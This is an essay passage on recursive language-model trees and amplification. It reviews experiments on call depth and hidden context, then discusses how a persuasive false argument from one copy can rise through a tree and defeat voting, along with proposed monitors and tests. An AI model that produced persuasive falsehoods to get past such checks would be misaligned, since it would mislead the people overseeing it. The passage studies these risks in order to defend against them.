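GPT-5 scored zero on the research task because the documents didn't fit in its context window. On three of the tasks, most of the improvement came from letting it search the text with code, before it called any other model. Going deeper than one level clearly helped only on the pairs task, where the work grows with the square of the number of entries, and that test had just 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder answered 66% of the questions about code correctly without calling other models and 56% at depth 1.

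*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Results were worse at depth 2 than at depth 1 in three of the four cases.

| Model and task | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, finding a hidden phrase | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi, finding a hidden phrase | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek, labelling and counting | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi, labelling and counting | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

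DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the phrase alone, about a minute and a half at depth 1, and nearly six minutes at depth 2. In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text and replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which weren't in the text. Another time it spent over 12 minutes checking and rechecking its labels.

Wang ran each condition once with 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to fewer than two questions. The slowdown, though, is much too large to be chance. DeepSeek's score of zero when it worked alone is misleading, because it had found the answers but wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format. This makes depth 1 look more helpful than it was.

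The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Wang's counting texts were at most half as long as those in the original test, and a model that can find a phrase perfectly on its own gains nothing from assistants. Depth seems to help when the task is too big for one model and to do harm otherwise. Dana would probably find the same. A committee wouldn't help her find out whether anyone recalibrated the monitor on Tuesday, because she can look in the log.

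Models can also learn to use their assistants better. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model used code and calls, its scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with its training scores. When it had to read everything itself, it often scored higher in training but improved much less on the long versions. With calls, a longer text meant more passages of the usual size, so no model in the tree received an unfamiliar kind of question.

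Zhang and colleagues mostly used one level of calls, which they consider just as expressive as several. The theorem about deep recursion seems to contradict them, since it implies that a tree with a fixed number of levels is no more powerful than one model that summarises its notes. I think the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a copy's memory.

The theorem limits everything a copy stores while it works, including its notes. A recursive language model can put its results into the program's variables, which have no comparable limit. Similarly, a Dana with an endless filing cabinet might not need many levels of copies below her.

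### Seeing only your own question

Hiding the rest of the problem from each copy may itself be an advantage. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to calculate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. Two networks learned from the same worked examples, but one could read all the working so far, while the other could read only the part it was currently solving.

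Both networks were nearly perfect on problems as long as those in training. On problems 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the network that saw one part at a time was right 99.6% of the time, and the one that saw everything was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. On problems more than five times as long, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the network that saw everything had learned a shortcut. They built training problems in which the final answer always matched a number from much earlier in the working, and test problems in which it did not. The network that saw everything copied the earlier number 93% of the time and was right 7% of the time. The other network couldn't see that number and was right 87% of the time.

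They also prove that if a network reads only the current question and answered it correctly in training, it will answer it correctly inside any larger problem. This guarantee doesn't cover new questions. A copy of Dana who has to say whether anyone recalibrated the monitor faces a familiar question, however odd the larger problem is. But tonight's tree probably also needs at least one copy to judge a compound that nobody has studied, which is a new question.

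Hiding the context helped these networks because the value of "double(2)" doesn't depend on the expression around it, but it hurt Ought's judges because the meaning of "kids" in a film review depends on the rest of the review. So before Dana sends a copy a question, she has to work out what that copy needs to know. If she leaves out that the river flooded last week, every copy who gets the question will lack that fact, and a vote among them won't reveal the omission.

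### Bad advice that persuades

Unlike a slip in arithmetic, a convincing argument for a wrong answer makes people more likely to believe it, and a deeper tree is more likely to contain such an argument. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a false argument that Dana would find irresistible. With 363 people below her, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of them produces such an argument. With ten levels below her, there are 88,572 people, and it is practically certain that at least one does. If each copy forwards whatever convinces her most, the argument reaches the top, as Wentworth feared.

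Voting can stop this only if the copies vote early enough. If the argument occurs to one copy by chance while two others answer the same question separately, they will outvote her. But if all three first read the argument, or the same forged laboratory report, it will convince them all, because they are the same person. Copies should therefore give their answers before they see anyone's reasons. That is feasible when the question is how many hours the water will take to reach the hospital. It is much harder with open-ended advice, because no two replies are alike and so votes can't be counted.

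Barnes told Filan that persuasive falsehoods are definitely a problem for debate and may be one for amplification, which has a better chance of avoiding it. She suggested using monitors to watch for suspicious persuasion, banning some styles of argument, and not searching too hard for the most convincing answer. In debate, the judge can also question a copy of an AI saved before the later arguments, to see whether its answers are consistent. Dana could similarly describe the bare facts to a copy who hasn't heard the argument and ask what she thinks of them.

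Another copy of Dana would share her weaknesses, so the monitor should be an imitation of someone else. An imitation of Omar might immediately see what is wrong with an argument that Dana finds irresistible. This is a reason to include different people in the tree even when they know nothing that Dana doesn't.

### An experiment with imitated people

None of these experiments used imitations of a particular person. Ought's judges were different real people, Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of the person, and the recent systems use models that nobody trained to imitate anyone in particular. The arithmetic of errors applies to any tree. DeepSeek's endless rechecking may be peculiar to models like it, but a faithful imitation of Ought's judges would overlook the missing evidence as they did.

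A utility could test a tree of Danas on past incidents whose causes it later found. It would first record the real Dana splitting up such problems with the imitator's help. It would then run trees with zero, one, two, three and five levels below the top, each with the same total amount of thinking, so that only the depth differed.

To measure shared mistakes, the utility could put the same small question to a hundred fresh copies and count how often the wrong answers match. It could repeat this with imitations of other engineers to find out how much a mixture of people would help. The real Dana should answer some of the questions too. If she would make the same mistake, the utility needs a different adviser, and if she wouldn't, it needs a better imitation of her.

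The utility could also plant false replies at the bottom of the tree, some as bare statements and others with a persuasive argument, and record how many levels up each kind gets. If only the replies with arguments reach the top, more voting won't correct the tree's answers.

Such a test would need many more cases than Ought had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 69%, the utility would need about 2,200 incidents at each depth, or fewer if it used the same incidents at every depth. No single utility has that many contamination scares on record, so the utility would have to pool its records with others or begin with ordinary engineering questions that Dana can split up and somebody else can mark.
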